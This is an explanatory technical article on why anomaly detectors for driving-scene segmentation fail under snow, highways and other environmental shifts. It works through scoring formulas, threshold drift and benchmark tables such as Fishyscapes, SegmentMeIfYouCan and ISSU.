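# Why out-of-distribution detectors for road scenes fail in snow, on highways and in other unfamiliar environments

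## What a road-scene anomaly detector does

A road-scene anomaly detector marks the parts of a camera image that show lost cargo, a wild animal, debris from another vehicle or anything else outside the classes the vehicle's vision network has learned. Researchers also call it an out-of-distribution detector because it looks for inputs that differ from the training data. A driving system can respond to such a warning by handing control to a person, an example that *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses to motivate the field.

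These detectors often lose accuracy when the weather, light, type of road or camera differs from the training images. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) describes the typical mistake, in which the detector confuses a new environment with a new object and gives ordinary road and cars high anomaly scores.

### A mattress and a list of 19 classes

Suppose a mattress falls off a van on a city street and lands in the lane. The car behind has a camera, and a neural network performs semantic segmentation on each image, assigning every pixel to one class from a fixed list of 19, such as road, building, sky, person or car. None of the classes fits a mattress.

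For each pixel, the network computes 19 numbers, one per class. A function called softmax converts these into 19 positive shares that add up to one, and the class with the largest share becomes the pixel's label. No output stands for "none of these", so every pixel gets one of the 19 labels, even when the object belongs to none of the classes. The network therefore labels the mattress as sidewalk, car or a patchwork of several classes, and more training on the same 19 classes would not fix this.

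The wrong label often comes with a large share. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the winning digit received a share of 91% on average. They attribute this to the exponential function inside softmax, which turns small differences between the raw numbers into large differences between the shares. But they found that unfamiliar inputs tend to get a lower winning share than familiar ones, and the earliest detectors relied on that difference.

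### The Cityscapes training set

The 19 classes come from Cityscapes, a collection of street images that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, most of them German (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). Annotators labelled 5,000 of the images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each. Of these, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The annotators used 30 classes, but the benchmark excludes those that are too rare, leaving 19. They marked unclear regions "void", and both training and scoring skip void pixels.

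The recordings cover inner-city streets in spring, summer and autumn. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow, because they thought such conditions required specialised techniques and datasets. All images came from one stereo camera system mounted behind the windshield. Even within this narrow range of conditions, a network that the team trained on the 500 validation images scored 4.5 percentage points higher on test images from cold, mostly cloudy days than on the whole test set. They suspected that softer light was the reason.

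### Score and threshold

A detector outputs an anomaly score for each pixel in addition to the label map. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) defines the score as a function s that takes an image and returns one real number per pixel, which should be higher for anomalies than for known classes. The detector reports every pixel whose score exceeds a chosen threshold δ.

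The anomaly score can come from the segmentation network itself. The simplest version scores each pixel by how small a share the network gives its top class. In the design that Gao, Yan and He treat as common, the same weights produce both the labels and the scores, so a change in the image that disrupts one is likely to disrupt the other.

Such a detector can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, a normal pixel, such as one showing road, scores above the threshold, and the car may brake for nothing. In a missed anomaly, a mattress pixel scores below the threshold, and the car may drive into the mattress. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A threshold can prevent both errors only if every mattress pixel scores higher than every normal pixel.

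Benchmarks can use labelled test images to choose the threshold. Chan, Lis and colleagues' *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a public test of road anomaly detectors, by default uses the threshold that best balances precision and recall on those images. A car in traffic has no labelled images of the street ahead, so its designers must set the threshold beforehand, using whatever images they have.

### New objects and new environments

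Let P be the distribution from which the training images X and their labels Y came, Q the distribution in use, and C the list of 19 classes. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, separate two kinds of change, which in this notation are:

- Environmental shift: Q(X) ≠ P(X), while the true label of every pixel still lies in C.
- Semantic shift: the true label of at least one pixel lies outside C.

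An environmental shift changes how the known classes look or how often they appear, while a semantic shift brings in something that belongs to none of them. Most papers call environmental shift "covariate shift" or "domain shift", and *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also uses "distributional shift". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds the condition that the relation between image and label stays the same, so a road under snow is still labeled as road.

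After heavy snow, a street like those in Cityscapes has a white lane and no visible kerb, but the correct label for each lane pixel, road, is still one of the known classes. This is environmental shift alone, so the detector should report no anomaly. If a mattress lies in the lane, its pixels have no correct label among those classes. The image then has both environmental and semantic shift, and the detector should mark the mattress but not the snow.

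A highway is a subtler case. A city-trained network receives images with long stretches of asphalt, few pedestrians and perhaps no traffic light for many kilometres. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020), in *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, tested this kind of change by running a network trained on Cityscapes on images that included countryside and highway scenes. *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (2022), which deals with laser-scanner data, calls it "scene shift" and lists it separately from changes in the sensor and changes in appearance. The highway has the same list of classes as the city but in a different mix, so the detector should report nothing on an ordinary highway and only the mattress if one is lying there. A mattress on the dry summer street is a semantic shift with no change of environment.

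*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes along which a test image can differ from the training set, because they can occur separately or together. They are only partly independent in the pixels, however. As Yang and colleagues point out, a change in the labels also changes the images, so Q(X) ≠ P(X) is true of the summer mattress as well. A test that only measures whether an image looks unlike the training images therefore responds to both kinds of change.

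Whether an object is an anomaly depends on the class list, not on how strange the object looks. Chan and colleagues state that a car in a new colour is not an anomaly, however rare the colour. They also note that some classes have unclear boundaries (is a van a car? is a rickshaw?), and they mark ambiguous regions as void and exclude them from the score. A strong change of environment can also create such ambiguity. Because of this ambiguity, they run a second task, obstacle segmentation, in which any object on the road counts, whether or not its class is on the list. Shoeb and colleagues instead reserve "anomaly" for odd members of known classes, such as an unusual type of vehicle, and use "out-of-distribution object" for what Chan and colleagues call an anomaly.

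### Three ways to count the errors

Suppose a detector scores a tiny image of 1,020 pixels, of which 20 show the mattress and 1,000 show normal things. Sorted from highest score to lowest, the pixels fall into six groups. Each row of the table shows what the detector flags if the threshold lies just below one of the groups. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that show the mattress, and recall is the share of mattress pixels that the detector flags.

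| Group, from highest score | Pixels in the group | Mattress pixels flagged (of 20) | Normal pixels flagged (of 1,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mattress | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 normal | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 9 mattress | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 4 | 400 normal | 19 | 500 | 4% |
| 5 | 1 mattress | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| 6 | 500 normal | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the smallest share of normal pixels that the detector must wrongly flag to catch at least 95% of the anomaly pixels. Lower is better. Here 95% means 19 mattress pixels. The detector reaches that number at group 3, where it has wrongly flagged 100 of the 1,000 normal pixels, so its FPR95 is 10%.

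AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomaly pixel scores higher than a random normal one. With 20 anomaly pixels and 1,000 normal ones, there are 20,000 possible pairs. The ten mattress pixels at the top each outscore all 1,000 normal pixels, the next nine outscore 900 each, and the last outscores 500. The anomaly pixel therefore scores higher in 18,600 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 93%. Random guessing gives 50%.

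Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here, it is the average of the 20 precision values measured as the threshold is lowered to include each mattress pixel in turn. The first ten values are 100%, the next nine are between 10% and 16%, and the last is 4%, so AP is 56%. A higher AP is better.

Papers on road scenes, such as *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021), often report all three. They can make the same detector look quite different, mainly because anomaly pixels are rare. If the same image had ten times as many normal pixels, spread over the groups in the same proportions, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AP would fall to 51%, and precision at the FPR95 threshold would drop from 16% to under 2%. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), another test of road anomaly detectors,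 ranks methods by AP for this reason, and adds FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

AP depends on how rare the positives are, which makes it hard to compare between test sets. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that a detector that guesses at random has an AP roughly equal to the share of positives. That share is about 14% of the scored pixels in the anomaly set of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* and about 0.3% in its obstacle set. An AP of 20% is therefore close to random guessing on the anomaly set and far above it on the obstacle set.

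Counting by pixels also gives large objects more weight. If 19 of the 20 anomaly pixels belonged to the mattress and one to a distant wheel, a detector could miss the wheel and still reach 95% recall. For this reason, Chan and colleagues add measures that count connected regions.

In all these figures, anomalies are the positive class, as they are for Chan and colleagues and for Shoeb and colleagues. Some work on classifying whole images, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), counts familiar inputs as positive instead. In those papers, the false positive rate at 95% is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones. In the mattress example, accepting 950 normal pixels means flagging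 only the top 50, so the threshold falls inside group 2 and ten of the 20 mattress pixels pass as normal. The rate is therefore 50%, compared with 10% under the road-scene convention. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers which cite one another switch between the two versions without saying so. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but AP changes.

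All three measures depend only on the order of the scores within a test set, and FPR95 sets a new threshold for each set. If snow raised every score in a test set by the same amount, all three numbers would stay the same, but a car with a threshold fixed on summer images would flag more of the road, possibly all of it. A change of environment affects the measures only when it shifts some scores more than others. This happens when snow raises the scores of normal pixels more than those of the mattress. It also happens when a test set mixes snowy and clear images. Shoeb and colleagues, for example, pool the pixels of all images before computing the measures, so a snowy road is ranked against a mattress on a dry one.

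## How a change of scene pushes normal pixels over the threshold

Most anomaly scores are based on how strongly a network responds to its known classes. Snow, fog or an unfamiliar camera can weaken that response to an ordinary road, which raises the road's score even though the image contains no unknown object. How far the score rises, and whether it exceeds that of a real anomaly, depends partly on the formula used to compute it.

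### What the common scores measure

A pixel's logits are its raw class scores before softmax. Let fₖ be the pixel's logit for class k, and pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) its softmax probability. The pixel's feature vector z is a longer list of numbers that describes it one layer earlier in the network. In all the formulas below, a higher value means the pixel looks more anomalous.

| Score | Formula | What it depends on |
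|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −maxₖ pₖ | Gap between the top logit and the others |
| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | How evenly the shares spread over the classes |
| Maximum logit | −maxₖ fₖ | Height of the top logit |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(fₖ) | Height of all logits, mostly the top one |
| Mahalanobis distance | minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ) | Distance of the features from the nearest class average |
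| Rejected by all (RbA) | −Σₖ tanh(Lₖ) | Total votes for the known classes |

These are still the usual baselines. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for finding unknown objects in laser-scanner data, applies all of them except the Mahalanobis distance.

Softmax divides by a sum over all classes, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The maximum softmax probability therefore depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. Entropy is also computed only from the class probabilities. It is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a measure closely related to entropy and found that its results correlated highly with those of the maximum softmax probability. Shoeb and colleagues point out that entropy also rises when a pixel is ambiguous between two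 known classes, so it indicates unknown objects reliably only if the images contain no ambiguous pixels.

The maximum logit skips the softmax step. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because softmax splits a familiar object's probability among similar classes, and the low top probability then makes the object seem unfamiliar. The benefit depends heavily on how many classes there are and how similar they are. Switching from the softmax score to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% on a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, but by only 0.14 points on a classifier with ten fairly distinct classes. Cityscapes has only 19 classes, but some, such as road and sidewalk, become much harder to tell apart once snow covers the kerb.

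Energy is a smoothed version of the maximum logit with the sign reversed, so when one logit leads by several units, the energy is close to the negative of that logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) shows that ordinary classifier training lowers the energy of the training images, which is why low energy indicates familiar input. It also shows that the logarithm of the top softmax share equals the energy plus the top logit. Adding the top logit cancels much of the useful signal, because familiar images tend to have both a lower energy and a higher top logit. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar and an unfamiliar image had top shares of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

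Liu and colleagues consider it an advantage that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, meaning roughly how common such an image was in training. In road scenes, this helps detect unknown objects, but it can also flag normal pixels in a snowy street, because such streets are rare in Cityscapes too.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the Mahalanobis distance as a detection score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. From the training images, they compute the average feature vector μₖ of each class and a single covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, after dividing out that variation. Suppose the training features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 3 in another. A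 pixel three units from its class average then scores 9 if it lies in the first direction and only 1 if it lies in the second. Even a small displacement therefore raises the score a lot in a direction that hardly varied in training. If all training images show dry streets, a feature that responds to snow may well be such a direction.

*RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) uses Mask2Former, which proposes regions of the image and classifies each region, whereas the networks described so far classify each pixel separately. Each proposed region n has a mask value Mₙ between 0 and 1 for every pixel and a probability Pₙ(k) for every class k. A pixel's total for class k is Lₖ = Σₙ Pₙ(k) · Mₙ. RbA applies tanh to each total, which gives a value between 0 and 1, then sums these values over the known classes and reverses the sign. A pixel therefore gets a high score when no region assigns it strongly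 to any known class. Because Lₖ is a sum over regions and not a raw per-pixel logit, values from one kind of network cannot be used in the formula for the other.

### A snowy road that outscores an object

The following logits are invented to show the arithmetic, and the example network has only three classes: road, sidewalk and car.

| Pixel | Logits | Softmax score | Entropy | Max-logit score | Energy |
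|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | (10, 2, 1) | −0.9995 | 0.004 | −10 | −10.0 |
| Unknown object, clear weather | (5, 3, 2) | −0.84 | 0.52 | −5 | −5.2 |
| Snowy road | (4, 3, 2) | −0.67 | 0.83 | −4 | −4.4 |
| Road with the kerb hidden | (8, 7.5, 1) | −0.62 | 0.67 | −8 | −8.5 |
| Road with all logits lower by 6 | (4, −4, −5) | −0.9995 | 0.004 | −4 | −4.0 |

In clear weather, every score easily separates the road from the object. With energy, for example, any threshold between −10.0 and −5.2 flags the object but not the road. But the snowy road scores higher than the object in all four columns, so any threshold low enough to catch the object also flags the snowy road.

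The last two rows show that the scores can rank the same road differently. When snow hides the kerb, the network may respond strongly to both road and sidewalk. The softmax score and entropy then make the road look more anomalous than the object, while the maximum logit and energy correctly rank it as more familiar. If the weather instead lowers all logits by the same amount, softmax and entropy do not change, but the maximum logit and energy now make the road look more anomalous than the object. Which of these happens depends on how the weather changes the statistics inside the network. When Gao and colleagues added simulated smog, colour changes and blur to test images, FPR95 rose from 18–24% to 90–100% across all four scores. Switching between these formulas is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

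RbA has a better chance when the network splits its votes between known classes. Nayal and colleagues grouped pixels by their votes and found four patterns. Normal pixels get one strong vote, and unknown objects get almost none. Pixels on the boundary between two known classes get two moderate votes, and ambiguous background gets several weak ones. Boundaries and ambiguous areas look anomalous if the score uses only the highest vote, but RbA adds all the votes together. In an invented example, a snowy road gets votes of (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and an unknown object gets (0.05, 0.05, 0.02). The highest votes are 0.3 and 0.05, and the RbA scores are −0.59 and −0.12, a wider gap. But if snow weakens the votes for the road to (0.04, 0.02, 0.01), its RbA score is −0.07, and the road again looks more anomalous than the object.

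*Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (Zhang, Sakmann et al., 2023) handles boundary pixels differently, by subtracting the lowest logit from the highest. A boundary pixel has only a moderate top logit, but its lowest logit is very low, so the difference stays large. Unknown objects tend to have low logits for all classes and a small difference. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which uses real street images with small obstacles, a network fine-tuned with pasted-in objects had an FPR95 of 5.5% with this score and 6.4% with the maximum logit, though AP was about one point lower with this score. In the invented example, the differences are 9 for the clear road, 3 for the object and 2 for the snowy road, so the snowy road is still rated the most anomalous.

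### How many pixels cross the threshold

The number of false alarms depends on how the scores of many pixels are distributed. Suppose that the scores of normal pixels follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of anomaly pixels follow a curve of the same width centred at 4. All results from these curves are illustrative arithmetic too. To catch 95% of the anomaly pixels, the threshold must be about 2.36, and 0.9% of the normal pixels score above it. The AUROC is 99.8%. Good detectors reach similar figures on familiar scenes. For example, PEBAL, the detector from the 2021 paper on energy-biased abstention learning, had an AUROC of 99.6% and an FPR95 of 1.5% on Gao and colleagues' uncorrupted images.

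If snow raises the average score of normal pixels from 0 to 2 and the anomaly scores don't change, the threshold is only 0.36 standard deviations above the new average, and the detector flags 36% of all normal pixels.

The effect on precision is larger because anomalies are rare. If a mattress fills 0.3% of a one-million-pixel image, the detector flags 2,850 of the 3,000 mattress pixels. In clear weather, it also flags about 9,200 normal pixels, so precision is about 24%. In snow, it flags about 360,000 normal pixels, and precision falls to 0.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues report that anomalies fill an average of 0.11% of the image in the Lost and Found dataset and 0.83% in their own BDD-Anomaly. With the same two bell curves, snow would reduce precision from 10% to 0.3% at the lower share and from 46% to 2% at the higher one.

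AUROC, by contrast, falls only from 99.8% to 92.1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest calling anything above 90% "excellent", though they describe this rule of thumb as debatable. Under that rule, the detector would still be rated excellent while marking more than a third of the street as unknown.

A carmaker may not have enough labelled anomalies to find the threshold that catches 95% of them. Liu and colleagues set the threshold using only familiar data, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of familiar inputs. If that fraction is 95%, the threshold in the example is 1.64, and the detector flags 5% of normal pixels in clear weather and 64% in snow.

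### Broken rankings and outdated thresholds

Snow may also change the scores of the anomalies, since the mattress lies in the same snow. In the next table, the threshold stays at 2.36, as if the designers had set it in clear weather, and one or both curves shift by two units.

| Change | Centre of normal scores | Centre of anomaly scores | FPR95 | Normal pixels flagged at 2.36 | Anomaly pixels caught at 2.36 |
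|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clear weather) | 0 | 4 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Normal scores rise | 2 | 4 | 36% | 36% | 95% |
| Both rise | 2 | 6 | 0.9% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| Both fall | −2 | 2 | 0.9% | under 0.001% | 36% |
| Anomaly scores fall | 0 | 2 | 36% | 0.9% | 36% |

When only the normal pixels' scores rise, they overlap more with the anomalous pixels' scores, and no threshold can separate the two groups as well as before. This ranking failure shows up as a higher FPR95.

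When the scores of normal and anomalous pixels rise together, FPR95 stays at 0.9% because its threshold is reset for the new scene. A car that keeps its old threshold, however, flags 36% of the normal pixels, the same share as in the ranking failure. Raising the threshold by two units would fix this threshold failure completely, whereas a ranking failure needs a different score or network.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests an image classification detector for adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to fool a classifier. The detector's threshold is meant to flag 5% of harmless images, and it flagged 5.6% of new images of the usual kind. Mild changes in brightness and contrast made little difference, but the detector flagged too many harmless images after severe pixelation or noise. Computing a new threshold from images with the same distortion brought the rate to between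 4.5% and 5.4% for all five kinds of change tested.

A threshold set at the 95th percentile of the new normal scores will flag about 5% of normal images, however well or badly the detector now ranks attacks above normal images. Resetting the threshold therefore solves the problem only if the detector also catches as many attacks as before. It also requires data from the new conditions. With 100 calibration images, the false-positive rate averaged 5.25% but varied by about two percentage points.

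Thresholds can be wrong even without a change of weather. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on their training data had 1.94 times the intended false-positive rate on familiar test data. The cause was a difference in the spread of the features, and correcting their average did not help. In the bell-curve example, widening the normal scores from a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5, with the centre still at 0, raises the flagged share from 0.9% to 5.8%. Subtracting an offset would not correct this.

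Some detectors are more fragile than others in a way that FPR95, AP and AUROC do not show. Shoeb and colleagues warn about detectors whose useful scores lie in a narrow range. Dividing every score in the example by 100 leaves the ranking and all three measures unchanged, but a drift of 0.02 then does as much damage as a drift of 2 did before. Region-level results can hide problems too. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan and colleagues by default delete flagged regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly set and 50 pixels on the obstacle set, so scattered false alarms may not be counted.

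*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) proposes plotting both error rates against the threshold and averaging the areas under the two curves to get a measure called AUTC. One model in its comparison had an AUROC above 95% but the worst AUTC, because its scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs were too close together. AUTC penalises this closeness, but it does not reveal a shift common to normal and anomaly scores. For scores between 0 and 1, the two areas equal the average normal score and one minus the average anomaly score, so if snow adds 0.1 to both averages, the changes cancel out and AUTC stays the same. The plot is more useful here because it would show both curves moving to the right.

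### Good rankings that do not mix

A detector can fail in a third way, even if it ranks pixels well within each image and its threshold was not set on another day's data. Suppose that half the images in a test set are clear, with scores centred at 0 for normal pixels and 4 for anomalies. In the snowy half, both centres are two units higher. FPR95 is 0.9% within each half. If we pool all the pixels, as Shoeb and colleagues do, the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies is about 2.72, and the overall FPR95 is about 12%.

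At this threshold, the detector flags 24% of normal pixels in the snowy images and 0.3% in the clear ones. It catches nearly every anomaly pixel in the snow but only 90% of them in clear weather. Averaging the FPR95 of each half would give 0.9% and hide this difference. The pooled FPR95 is more relevant for a car with one fixed threshold for all weather, and the average for a car that can set a correct threshold for each image.

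The same difficulty arises in detecting machine faults from sound. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes how anomaly scores shift when the recording conditions change. The best thresholds for the old and new conditions differ substantially, so using a single threshold for both worsens detection. The scores usually also separate normal from faulty sounds less well in the new conditions. Adding a few recordings from the new conditions to the training set typically has a negligible effect, because recordings from the old conditions greatly outnumber them. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that the distances they are based on are distributed more evenly across the two conditions.

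*OoDDINO* (2025) argues that one fixed threshold does not suit different images, or even different parts of one image. Its method first runs an object detector to find suspicious regions. Two small networks then use the normalised score map to set one threshold for pixels inside those regions and another for pixels outside. A pixel inside a region can therefore pass its threshold with a lower score than a pixel outside that fails, so the method can change the ranking of pixels as well as remove an offset. Whether this improves or worsens the ranking in snow depends on whether the object detector still finds the right regions.

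Gao and colleagues adjust the scores of each image separately. They observed that the scores within an image usually form two peaks, the lower one for normal pixels and the higher one for anomalies. They fit two bell curves to these peaks, take the point where the curves cross as the new zero, and divide by the standard deviation of the image's scores. If snow raises every score in the image by two units, the zero also rises by two. The method can fail on images without anomalies, which are presumably what a car sees most of the time. It still fits two curves, and in a snowy street the higher one may fit the snow's scores.

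### How a change of scene hides real objects

An environmental shift can also make the car miss the mattress, though false alarms are more visible. In the two rows of the earlier table where anomaly scores fall, only 36% of the anomaly pixels exceed the frozen threshold. If normal scores fall as well, there are almost no false alarms and FPR95 stays at 0.9%, so the problem shows up neither in the car's behaviour on empty roads nor in the benchmark.

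An anomaly gets a low score when the network confidently assigns it to a known class. Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained on Cityscapes often labels unknown objects on the road as "road" with very high confidence, which they attribute to the large proportion of road pixels in the training images. They saw this on Lost & Found images, which closely resemble Cityscapes, so it can happen without a change of weather. Snow could make the problem worse by covering the object. If a mattress under snow produced logits of (9, 2, 1) in the three-class example, its energy would be −9.0. A threshold of −7 would then miss it, though it catches the uncovered object at −5.2.

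In Gao and colleagues' corrupted images, the overlap can be severe at the lower end too. FPR95 reached 100% for the softmax score and entropy, which means that at least 5% of the anomaly pixels scored no higher than almost every normal pixel.

Raising the threshold to stop false alarms can also cause misses. In the earlier case where snow raises the normal scores to 2 and leaves the anomalies at 4, the designers would have to raise the threshold to about 4.36 to get the false alarms back to 0.9%. The detector would then catch only 36% of the anomaly pixels. If they kept that threshold after the snow melted, it would still catch only 36%, compared with 95% at the old threshold.

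The same drop in confidence that makes an anomaly detector flag an ordinary car as unknown can make an object detector, which looks for known objects, miss the car. This is because an object detector reports a car only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two experiments on object detectors. Oksuz and colleagues tuned a detector's thresholds on validation images from the driving dataset nuImages, then ran it on another dataset, BDD45K, where most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted the confidence values of detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the Cityscapes dataset with artificial fog. The confidence values became more accurate, but the detectors still located objects less precisely in fog.

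## How much accuracy is lost on road-scene test sets

Published losses from a change of scene range from less than one percentage point of FPR95 to more than 90. Much of this spread comes from how researchers set up the comparison. Some alter the weather in a fixed set of images, or train the same detector in two countries and test both versions on the same streets. Others compare results from two collections of photographs that differ in scenery, objects, cameras and labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the environment. Nearly all of these figures measure ranking failures and leave out errors caused by an outdated threshold.

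### The test sets

Three of the collections are recent. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues present ISSU, a collection of Indian street scenes, in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) gathered ComsAmy from the internet to cover bad weather and remote places, and describe it in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce road scenes in six kinds of weather for *ClimaOoD*. The table also lists the older collections and DriveOSS, whose annotators labelled laser points instead of pixels.

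| Test set | Size | Anomaly share of all pixels | Scenes | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 public images, 275 for the online test | 0.23% | German city streets with small obstacles | Clear day |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 public images, 1,000 for the online test | 2.1% | Cityscapes images with inserted objects | As in Cityscapes for the public images |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 images | 9.9% | Web photos of three kinds of landscape | Clear |
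| RoadAnomaly21 (*SegmentMeIfYouCan*) | 100 images | 13.8% | Web photos of four kinds of landscape | Clear |
| RoadObstacle21 (*SegmentMeIfYouCan*) | 327 images | 0.12% | Small obstacles on two kinds of road | Clear, frost, night |
| ISSU, static part | 980 images | 2.2% | Crowded Indian roads | 848 day, 132 low light |
| ISSU, temporal part | 1,140 labelled video frames | 1.2% | Indian roads, filmed with a dashboard camera | Day and low light |
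| ComsAmy | 468 images | 13.0% | City, highway, country road, forest, desert, grassland, polar region | Clear, rain, night, frost, fog, blizzard, sandstorm |
| ClimaOoD | 1,200 generated images | 2.4% | City, highway, tunnel, petrol station, residential street, car park | Clear, rain, fog, snow, cloud, night |
| DriveOSS, test part | 3,759 laser scans | 1.16 million laser points | Towns, rural roads, car parks, industrial areas | Clear, cloud, night, rain, snow |

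Gao and colleagues report 372 images in RoadObstacle21, but the teams of Laskar, Liu and Xia all report 327, so two digits may have been swapped. The 0.12% in that row is a share of all pixels, while the 0.3% given earlier is a share of only the scored pixels, which show the road surface or an obstacle.

ISSU is the only one of the camera collections with its own training images from the same kind of street. There are 3,436 of these images, and none contains an anomaly. ISSU's annotators used the 19 Cityscapes classes plus an anomaly label for objects on the road or within two metres of it, such as tyres, animals, construction material and deep potholes. They marked auto-rickshaws as void because these are not among the 19 classes but are too common in India to count as anomalies.

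### Smog on the same 30 images

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of smog, colour shifts and blur on FS Static-C, an altered copy of the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static. Each alteration had a 50% chance of being applied to each image, so about one image in eight should have stayed unchanged. Both versions have the same objects and labels, and the same detectors were tested on both, so any loss of accuracy comes from the altered appearance.

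| Detector | AUROC, original → altered | AP, original → altered | FPR95, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 92.4 → 70.9 | 19.1 → 10.5 | 24.0 → 100 |
| Entropy | 93.1 → 71.2 | 26.8 → 14.3 | 23.3 → 100 |
| Maximum logit | 95.7 → 74.1 | 38.6 → 23.6 | 18.3 → 89.9 |
| Energy | 95.9 → 74.0 | 41.7 → 22.4 | 17.8 → 89.9 |
| Meta-OoD | 97.6 → 78.3 | 72.9 → 52.3 | 13.6 → 100 |
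| PEBAL | 99.6 → 67.6 | 92.1 → 57.0 | 1.5 → 97.2 |

Meta-OoD and PEBAL both train on images with pasted-in foreign objects, a technique called outlier exposure. This training helped them on the original images but did not protect them on the changed ones. PEBAL had the best AUROC of the six detectors before the change and the worst after it. It still had the highest AP, because many of the pixels it scored highest were anomalies.

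Gao and colleagues write in the paper's text that AUROC falls by 30% and FPR95 rises by 70% on average, but in these rows the average fall is 23 points and the average rise is 80 points.

They also tested PEBAL with each alteration separately. Blur raised its FPR95 from 1.5% to only 2.1%, the colour shift raised it to 6.3%, and smog raised it to 91.8%. With smog, its AUROC was 48.4% and its AP was 1.6%, roughly what random guessing would produce. PEBAL's AP on the mixed set is much higher, at 57.0%, probably because only about half of the images contain smog and PEBAL still ranks the objects well in the others.

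The alterations also make the ordinary labels less accurate. One measure of label quality is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Averaged over the known classes, PEBAL's IoU fell from 87.5% to 58.8%. So in smog, the network was confusing known classes with each other, apart from any errors on unknown objects.

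The altered images still contained the information needed to find the objects, since the adaptation method that Gao and colleagues propose brings PEBAL's FPR95 back to 2.9%. The experiment shows that a change of appearance alone can destroy a very good ranking. But it used only 30 images and a digital smog filter, so it gives little evidence of how often real fog does the same.

### Indian streets after training in India or on Cityscapes

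Laskar and colleagues trained each detector twice, once on the Indian training images and once on Cityscapes, and tested both versions on the same 980 Indian images.

Pixel-level detectors score each pixel or small patch separately, while mask-level detectors, such as RbA, score whole proposed regions. UNO is a mask-level detector with an extra output for unknown objects, and EAM scores each region before combining the results into a pixel map. Laskar and colleagues also rebuilt PEBAL on a mask-level network. The four mask-level detectors in the table use outlier exposure, and the two pixel-level ones do not. All figures are FPR95.

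| Detector | Type | Whole image, trained in India | Whole image, trained on Cityscapes | Road only, trained in India | Road only, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Mask-level | 3.9% | 80.7% | 1.7% | 68.9% |
| UNO | Mask-level | 3.0% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 90.8% |
| EAM | Mask-level | 4.2% | 95.4% | 1.6% | 93.4% |
| PEBAL | Mask-level | 4.4% | 64.9% | 1.9% | 40.8% |
| PixOOD | Pixel-level | 39.4% | 73.7% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
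| JSR-Net | Pixel-level | 56.1% | 55.7% | 8.4% | 11.9% |

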